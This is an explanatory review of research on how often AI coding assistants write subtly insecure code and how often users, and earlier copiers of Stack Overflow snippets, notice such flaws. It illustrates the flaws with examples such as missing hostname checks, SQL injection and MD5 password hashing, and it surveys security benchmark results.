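# Can users catch subtle security flaws in AI-written code?

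## What is a subtle security flaw, and why can working code hide it?

A security flaw is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or impersonate another user. Some of these weaknesses also make the program crash or print nonsense, so anybody running it can tell something is wrong. A subtle security flaw leaves the program's normal behaviour unchanged and shows only under attack, or to a reader who knows what to look for. Human programmers have always produced such flaws, and so do AI coding assistants, which turn a request in ordinary language into working code. The person who made the request usually decides whether to accept the result. That person may read the code line by line, or accept it with little or no reading, a practice popularly called vibe coding. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments that bear on how often people notice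 subtle flaws, but the results are hard to understand without some idea of what these flaws look like.

### Testing what a program does

Functional correctness means that a program does what its user asked on ordinary inputs. Checking it is straightforward in principle, because a tester can choose an input, run the program and compare the result with what was expected. On a log-in page, for example, the tester checks that the right password works and that a wrong one is refused. Security requires the page to keep strangers out whatever they type and however they tamper with the network. A tester can check only some of these cases, and an attacker can use one that was not tested.

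In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1997) compared a word processor with a safe. If a word processor prints a page, its print function works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still be easy for a safecracker to open. He concluded that "no amount of general beta testing will reveal a security flaw", where beta testing means giving an unfinished product to ordinary users to find problems. Thompson and Whittaker (2002), in *Testing for Software Security*, offered a reason. An ordinary bug is usually something the program should have done and didn't, while a security bug tends to be something extra that it does. Their example is a media player that plays every file perfectly but also leaves unencrypted copies in temporary storage. A tester who checks the sound and picture finds nothing wrong and has no reason to search the disk.

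Schneier's rule is slightly too strong, though, because a test designed around a security flaw can expose it. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) found broken security checks in banking apps and payment software, and thought that proper unit tests, which each exercise one small part of a program, should have caught most of them during development. But somebody must already have the attack in mind to write such a test, and a person who had it in mind would probably have written the code correctly.

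### An encrypted connection to the wrong server

Suppose a program has to send a customer's card number to a payment company. It uses TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, which many programmers still call SSL, its older name. TLS encrypts the traffic so that nobody along the route can read it. Encryption doesn't protect the card number if a thief runs the server that receives it, so the server also has to prove its identity. It does this with a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for identities) ties a cryptographic key to a name, such as payments.example.

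The program that receives the certificate must make two checks. The first, chain-of-trust verification, confirms that the certificate is genuine by following its signatures up to an authority the program already trusts. The second, hostname verification, confirms that the certificate belongs to the intended server by comparing the name in the certificate with the name the program set out to contact. Making only the first check is like examining a passport's watermark without looking at the photograph.

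Anyone who runs a website can get a genuine certificate for it, including an attacker. If the attacker also controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi access point, the program may connect to the attacker's machine instead of the intended site. Without the name check, the program will accept the attacker's certificate even though it names a different site.

| Who answers the program's call | Correct program | Program without the name check |
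|---|---|---|
| The payment company, with its own certificate | Connects and sends the data | Connects and sends the data |
| An impostor, with a certificate that no trusted authority signed | Refuses | Refuses |
| An impostor, with a genuine certificate for another name | Refuses | Connects and sends the data |

The two programs behave differently only in the last row. In ordinary use, only the first row occurs, and there the flawed program sends the same data under the same encryption as the correct one. Even a careful tester who tries a forged certificate will see the program refuse it and feel reassured. MITRE's *CWE-297*, a catalogue entry on this flaw, recommends setting up a server whose certificate is signed by a trusted authority but has the wrong name, then checking whether the program ends the connection. Hardly anyone would think of that test without already knowing about the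 flaw.

A fault of this sort fails silently, with no error message, failed test or visibly wrong result. Apache's *NET 579*, an undated bug report about a Java library for mail and file transfer, notes that the library would accept any valid certificate from any trusted authority "without error".

Reading the code can fail to reveal the flaw. The documentation for one automated code checker, GitHub's *Unsafe certificate trust*, shows a safe and an unsafe Java version that differ by one call, which the unsafe version lacks. Nothing in the unsafe version is wrong in itself, so only a reader who expects the missing call will notice the problem. A C sample from MITRE is more misleading. It fetches the certificate, calls a function with "verify" in its name, and confirms that the result is OK before doing confidential work, but the verification doesn't cover the name on the certificate.

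Both samples are cases of security API misuse. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a programmer calls to use a library. Misusing a security API means calling it in a way that works but violates the conditions its protection depends on. Oracle's *Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE) Reference Guide* shows how easily this happens. Java's ready-made class for secure web connections has checked host names by default since version 7, but the lower-level raw socket class leaves that check to the programmer. A programmer who switches from the ready-made class to the raw socket loses the check without warning.

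Georgiev and colleagues mostly blamed the designers of such libraries for giving application programmers low-level settings when they want a private connection to the right server. They also complained that the Java guide of the time mentioned the missing name check only in passing. Oracle now states it outright, more than once, but the warning reaches only people who read that part of the guide. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the professional developers in its experiment wrote connection programs that all worked, but none of the programs checked the name.

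The number 297 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a list of the kinds of weakness that occur in software and hardware. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains it with contributions from the security community. An entry typically describes a mistake and its consequences, shows an example of bad code and suggests ways to find the mistake. The entries form a hierarchy, in which CWE-297 falls under CWE-295, improper certificate validation in general. Researchers use CWE numbers as a shared vocabulary for types of flaw. A particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 156 reported vulnerabilities under CWE-297. One that appeared in March 2026 concerns Apache Ranger, a tool for controlling access to data.

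### Passwords, queries and negative holidays

Certificates are an awkward subject, and not every subtle flaw takes this much explaining. Experimenters who study code review have planted several simpler ones.

A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that a formula computes from the password and that can't easily be reversed. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers a registration program that used MD5 as the formula. Users of the site wouldn't notice a problem, because the right password opens the account and a wrong one doesn't. The flaw is in a single word of the code and is classified as CWE-327, use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. To recognize it, a reviewer has to know that MD5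 was designed to be fast, which lets anyone who steals the hashes test password guesses very quickly. One reviewer admitted to having thought MD5 was a good choice.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used a program for managing employees' holidays. One version looks up an employee by adding the ID a user typed to the text of a database query. This returns the right record for any normal ID. But the database receives a single string that doesn't mark which part the programmer wrote and which part the user typed, so input containing the query language's own punctuation can change what the query means. This flaw, SQL injection (CWE-89), is common in textbooks, and a reader who knows the pattern can spot it quickly. It can also cause visible errors. The same construction in a search by surname might fail on O'Brien because of the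 apostrophe, though few users would take that for a security warning.

The other version contains a function that calculates what an employee pays for extra days off by multiplying the number of days by a rate that depends on seniority, and then by ten. At a rate of 2, five days cost 100, but minus five days cost minus 100, so the company pays the employee. The program should have rejected the negative number, and its failure to do so is classed as CWE-20, improper input validation. The function is easy to follow because it only multiplies numbers and uses no cryptography or library that could be misused. To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to ask what happens when someone enters a number that no honest user would. Half of the values a standard Java integer can hold are negative, and a tester who tries one, five and twenty days checks none of them. Reviewers missed this flaw more often than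 the database one, which suggests that having seen an attack before matters more than how easy the code is to follow.

### From looking to repairing

To catch a flaw, a user has to look at the relevant code, recognise the flaw, judge that it matters, and repair it correctly. Reviewers in the holiday and password experiments later explained why they had missed things, and their explanations fit these four steps fairly well.

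Some participants in the 2021 experiment never really looked for the flaw. One had not thought about the database operation in any detail, and another had spent the first review checking whether the code was correct. Others saw the joined-up query but did not recognise it as a flaw; one told Braz and colleagues, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

Judgement is the easiest step to overlook. A few reviewers noticed the database flaw at once but weren't confident it was a real problem until the researchers warned them that the code contained one. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, one person who had passed over MD5 said there would presumably be a separate security assessment, and another expected that some other part of the software could change the setting. Either assumption might be right on a large team, but a person building something alone with an AI assistant has no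 colleagues to rely on.

Even then, the repair can go wrong. Georgiev and colleagues describe an Amazon payment library whose programmers tried to switch on the name check by setting an option to "true". The option takes a number, and the correct value is 2, which is also the default. "True" counts as 1, so their change turned the check off without warning. PayPal's programmers introduced the same mistake while updating an earlier version that was already broken. Sometimes nobody attempts a repair. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, one developer asked the AI assistant for a security review, received advice relevant to a flaw in the code, and finished the task without acting on it.

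A failure at any of the four steps leaves the flaw in place, so the chances of success at each step multiply. A user who succeeded at each step 80% of the time would correctly fix the flaw about 41% of the time. Review experiments mostly measure only some of these steps. In both of their studies, Braz and colleagues counted a flaw as found when a reviewer's comment identified it, and reviewers did not have to fix it.

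### Who is doing the looking

Braz and colleagues consulted two security engineers while preparing the 2022 experiment. Both found the planted flaws, though they knew the review was about security. Security engineering is a specialism, however, and a developer with years of professional experience may have little or no training in it. Such a developer has probably met well-known flaws at work, especially SQL injection, and can usually tell when code deserves a second look.

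A programmer without security training can read the code and would understand an explanation of any of these flaws, but may lack the fact needed to spot one, such as how old MD5 is or what a raw socket does not do. Someone who cannot program can judge the code only by how the program behaves, which a subtle flaw does not change. "Non-expert" means only a user without security training, so it covers both groups, and an experiment on one may be a poor guide to the other.

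Both experienced developers and people who cannot program vibe code, accepting code without reading it. An experienced developer may well know enough to recognise the flaw, but never looks at the code. A person who cannot program has no other way to work. Of the four flaws, that person has a decent chance of catching only the one in the holiday purchase, by entering a negative number to see what happens.

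## How often does AI-written code contain security flaws?

Published rates of security flaws in AI-written code range from about 40% to 100%, mostly because researchers count different things. The newest models do clearly better on several tests than those of early 2025. But when researchers set tasks where security mistakes are easy to make, roughly half of the code models write still contains one.

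### Filling in a missing piece

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws in code, has tested more than 100 AI models, many of them old, over four rounds. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56%, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. The summer 2026 round covered 11 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53%.

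For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode gave each model 80 tasks, each a single function with part of the code missing and a comment describing what should go there. The model could fill the gap securely or insecurely, and the prompt didn't mention security. One task asked for a database query that fetches a user's record by ID, which could introduce the same SQL injection flaw as in the holiday program. Veracode then used its own scanner, which reads code without running it, to check whether the model had filled the gap securely.

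The tasks cover four flaws equally, and the average hides very different results. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 87% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays what one visitor typed in such a way that another visitor's browser may run it as code. On log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, they passed 12%. (The four rates average about 49%, so the 56% presumably covers a different set of models.)

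The two low scores may be a little harsh, because avoiding either flaw requires knowing which data came from a user and whether another part of the program has already cleaned it. Veracode concedes that a model may not be able to work this out, and a model that sees only one function has very little information to judge from. But a cautious programmer would clean the data anyway. Veracode also checks only that the code compiles, so a model could pass by leaving out the risky operation. The company checked a small sample by hand and found this extremely rare.

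University researchers Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) made a similar but smaller comparison in *Security of LLM-generated Code*. They gave seven AI tools the same 81 requests for Python code, taken from a collection that other researchers had designed to draw out 12 common weaknesses. One request describes a web function that takes a picture's name from the web address, opens that file and sends it back. Google's Gemini wrote almost exactly this, so a visitor who types a path such as ../../etc/passwd in place of a picture's name can read other files on the server. IBM's watsonx used a function that only opens files inside the picture folder, though Gemini arguably followed the request more closely.

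All seven tools that Morkonda and colleagues tested wrote flawed code, and most of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The severity finding is weaker than it sounds because they rated severity by type of weakness, and 11 of their 12 types were high or critical before the tools wrote any code. The tools, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are also old by now, so the results are a poor guide to what a user would get today.

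### Attacking programs that work

A scanner can flag harmless code and miss a real flaw, so *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) attacked the programs instead. This benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, asks a model to write the whole back end of a small web application, the part that runs on the server and answers requests. The model has to write each of 28 applications in 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for such programs), for a total of 392 tasks.

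The researchers run the finished program in an isolated environment and send it ordinary requests to check that it works. Then they run attacks that security experts have written for that application. Some go through the program's public interface, for instance by requesting a file outside the permitted folder. Others examine what the program leaves behind, such as passwords stored in its database without proper protection. A successful attack proves that the program is insecure, but a program can withstand every attack and still have flaws, so the benchmark can only overstate security.

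Vero and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2025. For each model, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working programs, about 60% of those requested, but for every model, no more than 35% of the requested programs both worked and withstood the attacks.

These are small applications written from scratch, but much real programming consists of adding features to large existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for this kind of work. Its tasks come from open-source projects, averaging 236,000 lines of code, whose programmers had once introduced a security flaw and later fixed it. For each task, the researchers took the version just before the fix, removed the flawed feature, and had an AI write a request for it that described only what the feature should do. An AI agent,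 which can edit files, run the program and revise its work, then has to write the feature from that request.

The project's existing tests show whether the new feature works. The tests that the programmers added with their repair show whether it is secure. Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues ran both sets of tests on three versions of the project:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
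|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fails | Fails |
| Original feature, with the flaw | Passes | Fails |
| Repaired feature | Passes | Passes |

SusVibes, in the middle row, is especially relevant to subtle flaws because the ordinary tests had already failed to expose the original mistake in every one of its 186 tasks. In one task, the agent had to write the password check for Django, a popular web framework. When an account has no usable password, the secure version does some otherwise unnecessary work so that its response takes the usual time. The agent's version responded immediately. Nobody logging in would notice the difference, but an attacker could learn which usernames exist by timing the responses.

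The best agent in the original experiment ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced a working feature in 57% of tasks and a working, secure one in 11.8%, so 79% of its working features had a security flaw. When the researchers told the agent which kind of flaw to avoid, the share of tasks with a working, secure feature rose only to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its features worked.

A similar benchmark, SecureVibeBench, reconstructs the situations in which human programmers introduced flaws. Even the best agent tested on it produced few solutions that were both correct and secure, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code.

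### Scores for newer models

Newer agents have surpassed the SusVibes scores. Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, runs its own version of the benchmark on commercial agents as they come out. By June 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) listed 21 combinations of agent and model, which solved between 4.5% and 24.0% of tasks securely. In September, Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

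Fable 5.1 produced working code in 156 tasks (87.2%). Of those 156 solutions, 67 were secure and 89 (57%) still had the flaw. Endor Labs had earlier tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the same agent software that Zhao and colleagues used, and its figures imply that about 86% of that model's working code was flawed. Fable 5.1's rate is much lower, but a user who accepts any code that passes the tests would still accept flawed code more than half the time on tasks like these.

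One task that Fable 5.1 solved shows how small the difference between the two outcomes can be. It concerns Vyper, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run). When the compiled program copies an array, it must copy the data before it records the array's length. If it records the length first, a safety check can pass when it should fail, and the program may write outside the memory set aside for the array. The mistake is two lines in the wrong order, and Haynes notes that every functional test in the project still passes with it.

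The software around a model also affects how often it writes secure code. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, reported that Claude Fable 5 solved 29% of the tasks securely inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, but only 19.6% inside Anthropic's own Claude Code. Such scores therefore measure the model and software together, and a user with a different set-up may get noticeably better or worse code.

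Kadam, who works for a software company, reran BaxBench and SusVibes on thirteen models in October 2026. The leading closed models, which can't be downloaded, wrote programs that worked and withstood the BaxBench attacks 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 35% for the best model in early 2025. On SusVibes, the strongest models wrote working but insecure code in about four out of ten tasks. Across all thirteen models, security was closely correlated with general programming ability.

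This is hard to reconcile with Veracode's flat results. Part of the explanation is that a BaxBench program has to work before it can count as secure, so a model that writes more working programs will score higher even if the same share of them is secure. But the Endor Labs figures show improvement among working programs alone, and Kadam also found fewer security warnings per line of code from the stronger models. Veracode's tasks probably explain the rest of the difference. Half of them test for two flaws that even a stronger model can't reliably judge when it is shown only one isolated function.

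### From single features to whole applications

People who vibe code often put an entire application online, where a single mistake may be enough for an attacker. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications open to the public. They picked 200 of those at random.

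Four AI auditors examined each application and filed 11,150 reports in total. Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and discarded flaws that the AI tools had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent traced each candidate through the code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the authors reviewed these and confirmed 1,186 flaws. At least one flaw appeared in 91% of the applications, and the average was about six. About two thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

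A rate of 91% is compatible with the roughly 50% in the benchmarks, because a whole application has many places where a security mistake is possible. Suppose it has 23, and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 23 are right is 0.9 to the 23rd power, or about 9%, so the other 91% of such applications would have at least one flaw. For the same reason, an audit of large human-written applications might also find flaws in most of them, but Deng and colleagues studied only AI-written ones, so we can't tell from their figure.

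### What the percentages count

Some reported rates are high largely because of how researchers looked for flaws. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for scripts that an office worker might use to collect prices from a website, send a batch of emails and sort files into folders. They reported exploitable flaws in all nine scripts. Their only reviewer was Claude Code, which they told to look for common security vulnerabilities and list no more than five. It listed exactly five for every script, 45 in all. Merging the duplicates left 17, including dead code (lines that never run) and a missing time limit on web requests. An AI reviewer given an instruction like that will probably list five items for almost any script.

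| Source | What was counted | Evidence of a flaw | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2026 | Fill-in tasks | The company's own scanner | 44% |
| Vero and colleagues | Working server programs | A successful attack | About half |
| Haynes, Claude Fable 5.1 | Working features | A failed security test | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | Working features | A failed security test | 79% |
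| Deng and colleagues | Live applications | AI audits, then two human reviewers | 91% |
| Kahn and Hastings | Office scripts | An AI asked for up to five problems | 100% |

A single experiment can yield different flaw rates, depending on whether they are calculated from all tasks or only from working code. Fable 5.1 left a flaw in 57% of its working features, but these flawed features made up 50% of all tasks, because in some tasks it produced nothing that worked. Kadam's "four in ten" is a share of all tasks. The share of working code is more useful to somebody deciding whether to accept a program, since they would probably have already rejected one that plainly doesn't work.

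Scanners' false alarms make code look less secure than it is, while the flaws they miss make it look more secure. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which scanners had overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Kadam also tried 29 techniques meant to make AI-written code more secure, comparing each with the simple method of generating several answers and keeping the best. With 23 of the techniques, an automatic detector found fewer insecure pieces of code, but only 6 increased the share of code that both worked and was secure. So a drop in warnings is weak evidence that a model has become safer.

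The choice of tasks probably matters most. Except for the office scripts and the finished applications, all these studies used tasks that the researchers had selected because a security mistake was possible. In an early and much-cited experiment, recounted by Kadam, Pearce and colleagues also gave GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI coding assistants, tasks built around high-risk weaknesses, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Neither that figure nor Veracode's 44% is an estimate for code in general. A function that calculates an average or changes the colour of a button offers few openings for an attacker. The benchmark rates apply to code for tasks such as log-ins, file uploads and database queries, which a typical web application does contain.

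### Would a human have done better?

SusVibes can't fairly compare AI with human programmers, because Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks in which humans had first written an insecure version and later a secure one. Humans therefore score zero on their first attempts, below Fable 5.1's 37.4%, but a perfect score on their final versions. According to Kadam, Asare and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Copilot. They recreated situations in which people had introduced flaws into C and C++ programs, and found that Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it produced the repaired code, though it didn't always repeat it.

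Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, reviewed several direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written code and found contradictory answers, some of which depended on the task. In one comparison, Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code. They gave the AI a short description and the opening line of each function, both taken from the finished human version, so the AI had a different starting point from the human. In another, Licorish and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions for 72 tasks, but a single person wrote all the human code. Experiments on people who work with an AI assistant also disagree, with one finding that they wrote less secure code and another finding no harm to security.

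Egli and Balebako set out conditions for a "species-fair" comparison, a term they take from research on human and machine performance. Humans and models should get the same instructions and computing environment. Researchers should confirm that a program works before judging its security, because otherwise a broken program can pass as a safe one. They should also match skill levels, rather than compare the strongest model with first-year students or a weak one with senior engineers. Egli and Balebako built software to run such comparisons and tried it on 13 exercises, but this trial tested the method and doesn't show whether humans or models write safer code.

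Choosing a human skill level to compare the AI with is especially awkward for vibe coding. A company deciding between an AI agent and its own developers needs to know how the agent compares with those developers. But someone who can't program would, without the AI, most likely have hired a professional, bought a finished product or gone without the program.

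## What do studies of copied code show about noticing insecure code?

Long before AI assistants, programmers were using code that they hadn't written and often couldn't judge. Many got it from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and readers vote on the answers. An answer often includes a snippet, a few lines of code that anyone can paste into a program to solve the problem. Someone who pastes in a snippet for encryption is in much the same position as someone who accepts code from an assistant, because they can see that the code runs but may not know enough to judge anything else about it. Researchers have searched more than a million apps for such snippets and interviewed some of the developers who used them. Their findings explain a good deal about how insecure code spreads, but they don't show how often people notice a flaw.

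### From forum posts to Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues did the largest search. They downloaded all of Stack Overflow as of March 2016 and selected the questions about Android and their answers, about two million posts. They kept snippets that called any of a list of security libraries, which handle jobs such as encrypting data and checking certificates. This left 3,834 different snippets, nearly two thirds of them from questions.

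Two reviewers read the 1,360 snippets that came from answers and labelled each one secure or insecure, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. They were lenient, counting code as secure if it fell short of good practice but wasn't easy to attack, or if its safety depended on a value the programmer would fill in later. Even so, they labelled 420 snippets (31%) insecure. Fischer and colleagues then used these labels to train a program to classify snippets by the words and symbols they contain. In its best test run, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. Across the whole collection, it classed 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.

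Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because Google Play distributes apps in a compiled form that looks nothing like the code a programmer types. Fischer and colleagues translated the snippets and 1,305,820 free apps into a common format, then graphed which instructions in each piece of code pass data to which others. They counted an app as containing a snippet if the two graphs were nearly the same and the app had all of the snippet's fixed values and calls to security functions. This method could find a snippet even if a programmer had renamed variables or added a few lines. The fixed values had to match exactly because a single word can decide whether encryption is strong or weak.

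"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of the Android apps it examined. Of those 200,672 apps, 196,403 (97.9%) had at least one insecure snippet, including 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

### What the 97.9% measures

One snippet was in 180,388 of the apps, or 92% of those with insecure code, so 97.9% shouldn't be read as the share of programmers who overlooked a flaw when they copied security code. The snippet replaces the TrustManager, the part of a Java program that decides whether a server's certificate is genuine, with a version whose methods are empty. This version accepts every certificate, so the app will connect to an impostor who makes a certificate with the right name on it.

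The results for other kinds of code look very different:

| Kind of code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |

For encryption with a shared key, secure and insecure snippets were about equally common, and nearly all the hashing code was secure. Developers may have used whatever the forum offered, which is a simpler explanation than their being better at judging hashing code than TLS code. Every custom TrustManager in the labelled answers was empty, while only a few of the hashing snippets were insecure.

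The developers also may not have copied the TrustManager from the forum. Fischer and colleagues identified this snippet by looking for empty methods with the right names, because an empty method contains no instructions to graph. A programmer who had never visited Stack Overflow could easily have written the same code. Apps also include libraries that their developers didn't write, so one copy in a popular advertising library could appear in thousands of apps.

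Fischer and colleagues found insecure TLS code that matched a snippet in a Stack Overflow question in 182,659 apps, and insecure TLS code that matched a snippet in an answer in only 22,040. They had assumed that people were more likely to copy from answers, since answers are meant to solve a problem. People who ask for help often post their own code, so some of these snippets were probably in circulation before anyone posted them. The researchers accept that they haven't proved where the code came from, but they think Stack Overflow is the likely source, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

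### What the developers said

A flaw in an app doesn't show whether the developer missed it or knew about it and went ahead. Bai, Akgul and Mazurek asked developers which it was in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019). They chose eight known cryptography mistakes, such as writing the encryption key into the program, and found Stack Overflow answers that contained them. Then they searched GitHub for projects with matching code and wrote to 2,257 of the developers, without mentioning security. Of these, 133 (about 6%) completed a survey, and 15 of those also gave an interview.

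Twelve of the 15 said they had consulted forums while writing the flawed project. Eight of those 12 had not considered security when deciding whether to use the code, so they did not look for a flaw. One described the approach as "Just take, use, and go on." The other four had thought about security and used the code anyway. Bai and colleagues did not establish whether these four looked and saw nothing wrong, or saw the problem and decided it was harmless. None of the 15 said that anyone had told them about the flaw before the interview.

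The researchers also asked how the flaw had got into the project. Eight developers said security hadn't been their priority, four said they hadn't known enough, and two said they had wanted the code to run efficiently. Only the last answer sounds like a deliberate trade-off. One of these two had used a fixed salt. A salt is a value that a program mixes with a password before turning it into a key, and it should be random so that an attacker can't prepare guesses in advance. The developer said the fixed salt was "probably" there because it took less time, which sounds more like a later guess than a memory of a decision. So perhaps two of the 15 knew about the problem and went ahead, and the evidence is weak even for them.

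After the researchers explained the flaw, seven of the 15 said it didn't matter in their project. Some may have been right. One sold a program for cheating at a video game and used the flawed code only to give each subscriber an identifier, which would be of little use to an attacker. But some may have been making excuses for their mistake. Eleven said they knew how to fix the flaw, but only two did. One deleted the project, another closed his GitHub account, and the rest changed nothing.

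The survey results were more favorable. Of 43 open-source developers who said they took security code from Stack Overflow, 36 described some way of checking it, most often by trying to understand how it worked. Bai and colleagues suspect that some respondents described what they thought they should do. When the researchers asked how they judged forum code in general, 20 of 104 respondents said they accepted it if it worked.

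### Votes, accepted answers and reputation

A programmer who can't judge a snippet might look for signs that other people trust it. Stack Overflow shows an answer's votes, whether the asker accepted it, and its author's reputation, a score that rises as readers vote for the author's posts. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) checked whether these signs point to secure code. They collected 1,429 answers containing Java security code that appeared on the site more than once in similar form, and labelled them by hand. They found that 644 (45%) were insecure. Among answers about TLS, 70% were insecure.

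Choosing the accepted answer was about as risky as choosing at random, since 239 of 536 accepted answers (again 45%) were insecure. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones (14 against 5), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.97) and a few very popular posts could account for it. Votes therefore don't seem to favour insecure code, but they don't help readers avoid it either. Users who gave secure answers had slightly higher reputations, but the difference was too small to be useful. Even "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, gave insecure answers about a third of the time.

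An insecure answer can earn votes because its flaw may be what makes the program work. When an app won't connect to a server, for example, an empty TrustManager makes the error message go away. Chen and colleagues examined a group of 32 near-identical answers that used one. The people asking had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a real product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

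High reputation often reflects expertise in something other than security. One author with about 27,700 reputation points answered two questions with nearly identical encryption snippets, each using the mode the asker had requested. One snippet used a sound mode, but the other used ECB, which reveals patterns in the data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. The author did not mention this weakness.

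Some answers were reasonable when they were written. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, four used TLS 1.0, which researchers broke only a few years later, so a reader who saw nothing wrong with it in 2009 had not missed a known flaw.

### Warnings and later corrections

Comments are more useful than votes when they name a problem. But in the 2017 study, insecure snippets with a warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one, and the empty TrustManager had warnings too. Popular posts attract both more copying and more comments, and the study doesn't show whether the warnings or the copying came first, so this result doesn't establish that people ignore warnings.

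In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) compared the histories of 1.5 million snippets with those of 11,479 popular GitHub projects, using the record Stack Overflow keeps of every version of a post. They found reused snippets in 2,824 projects, and 2,109 of these had a version that someone had since changed on the forum. They found no project that had adopted the later version. Most of the changes had nothing to do with security, but 43 projects were missing a fix for a bug or a vulnerability.

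In 29 cases, Jallow and colleagues could compare the date when the code entered the project with the date of the first comment about its flaw. In 17 of them, the comment came after the code, almost three years later on average. Developers added a forum snippet for handling XML documents to Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, in January 2012, when the post had no warning. Years later, a commenter pointed out that a malicious document could make the code disclose confidential data, and the forum version was not corrected until March 2021.

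In the other 12 cases, the warning had been on the page for an average of 495 days when the developer added the code. This is the closest these studies come to showing that developers missed or ignored a visible warning, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer may have found the same code elsewhere or never scrolled down to the comments. The 29 cases also don't include developers who read a warning and chose something else.

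Jallow and colleagues reported the problems to all 43 projects, and 33 provided a fix. Bai and colleagues got a much weaker response, probably because many of the projects in their study were small personal ones, while these were popular and well maintained. The maintainers of the popular projects seem to have left the flaw in place mainly because they didn't know about it.

### Experiments with documentation and libraries

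Studies of finished software can't rule out that people who copy from forums may be less careful to begin with. In an experiment, researchers can decide what help each person gets. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, gave 54 Android developers, some of them students, different sources to consult while they programmed security features. As Fischer and colleagues summarise the results, developers who used Stack Overflow wrote the most working code but also the most insecure code. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked. So the source itself seems to affect the code, and developers who judge a source by whether its code works will prefer the forum.

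Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, studied the libraries instead. They recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub and gave each one of five cryptographic libraries and two or three short tasks. The developers had to imagine writing an app for volunteers who collect evidence of pollution and human trafficking and whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, so they had good reason to take security seriously. On the hardest task, checking a certificate, only 22.4% of the developers who had it wrote a program that worked, and none of those programs was secure.

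Afterwards, each developer looked at their own code again and said whether they thought it was secure. In 78 of 396 working solutions (19.7%), the developer believed the code was secure but the researchers found that it wasn't. Because the 396 include solutions that really were secure, 19.7% understates how often developers were wrong about insecure code. If 30% of the 396 were insecure (about 119), developers would have been wrongly confident about 66% of the insecure solutions. If 60% were insecure, the figure would be 33%. Developers who weren't confident in their insecure code may still not have known what was wrong with it.

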